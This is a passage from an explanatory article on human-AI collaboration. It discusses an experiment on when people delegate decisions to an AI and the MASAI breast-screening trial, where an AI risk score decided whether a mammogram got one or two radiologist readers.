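| Information | Rise in the AI's rating from the general to the specific |
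|---|---|
| None | 9.8 points |
| Income charts | 6.5 points |
| AI performance charts | 3.0 points |
| Both | 8.5 points |

Spitzer and Holstein call this rise "AI optimism". Only the 3-point rise could be due to chance, and they conclude that information about the AI's performance removes the bias when shown on its own. This is uncertain because the group shown both kinds of chart saw the same performance information and was almost as optimistic as the group shown no charts.

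The name is also misleading because participants were optimistic only compared with their own earlier ratings. Their average ratings for specific cases were between 68% and 75%, below the AI's actual accuracy of 77% in the data from which the cases came. Part of the rise may reflect different scales, since participants gave their general ratings by agreeing or disagreeing with statements and their specific ratings on a slider from 0 to 100%.

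Participants delegated more when they felt less capable than usual or thought the AI more suited to a case, and the charts generally made these links stronger. But the charts did not significantly change how these feelings related to the accuracy of the final decisions. When participants felt unusually capable, they tended to keep the case, and accuracy was slightly lower. Delegation protects people from being swayed by a wrong answer from the AI, but they still have to work out, without seeing its answer, which cases it will judge better.

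Participants also received no feedback, so the experiment can't show whether people would become better at delegating with practice.

### Using AI to set the number of readers

The best evidence that a different arrangement can work in practice comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI system scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as Lund University explains, so the trial combined routing with advice.

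From April 2021 to December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to mammography screening with AI and 52,872 to the usual screening by two radiologists (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gives the trial's latest results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening.

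The interval cancer rates in the table come from HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026), the sensitivity and specificity from Diagnostic Imaging (2026), and the detection rates from an expert panel's paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
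| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers without more false alarms, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do. If at least one radiologist read every mammogram, that reduction implies that a second radiologist read only about 12 in 100.

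The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but this difference could be due to chance. The trial aimed to show that the rate was not meaningfully higher, and it did. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), according to epocrates. However, sensitivity can rise if screening finds additional cancers that would never have harmed anyone. The expert panel thinks this is unlikely to explain the result, because most of the additional cancers were small but invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group also had fewer large and invasive interval cancers, which supports the panel's view.

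Routing was easier here than in the experiment with GPT-5-mini, because the score only had to identify mammograms that should get a second reader, not those that a person would read better than the AI. The score appears to do this well. In a study of past mammograms, the version of the software that MASAI used gave the highest score to 87% of the cancers that screening had found and 45% of the interval cancers. Many of the cancers that radiologists missed would therefore have received extra attention.

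MASAI can't show which part of the arrangement produced the gain. The radiologists may have found more cancers because the AI marked suspicious areas, because they knew the risk score, or because they had fewer mammograms to read. Another screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the judgments independent by having two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result and using the AI as a third reader. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a meeting of radiologists, even if neither reader had selected it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this was better than conventional reading. Independent judgments can therefore also help in screening, although this arrangement added a reader, whereas MASAI removed one for most women.

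MASAI also had no AI-only arm, so it shows augmentation but can't test for synergy. It gives a health service the comparison it needs to decide whether to replace its second reader, but not whether it still needs the first.

Researchers could learn part of the answer by comparing the AI's scores for the women in the trial with their later diagnoses. They could count the cancers that radiologists found despite a low score and the interval cancers that followed a high one. But they could not fully count the AI's false alarms or the additional cancers it detected, because women whom the radiologists cleared did not have the further tests needed to show whether the AI was right.
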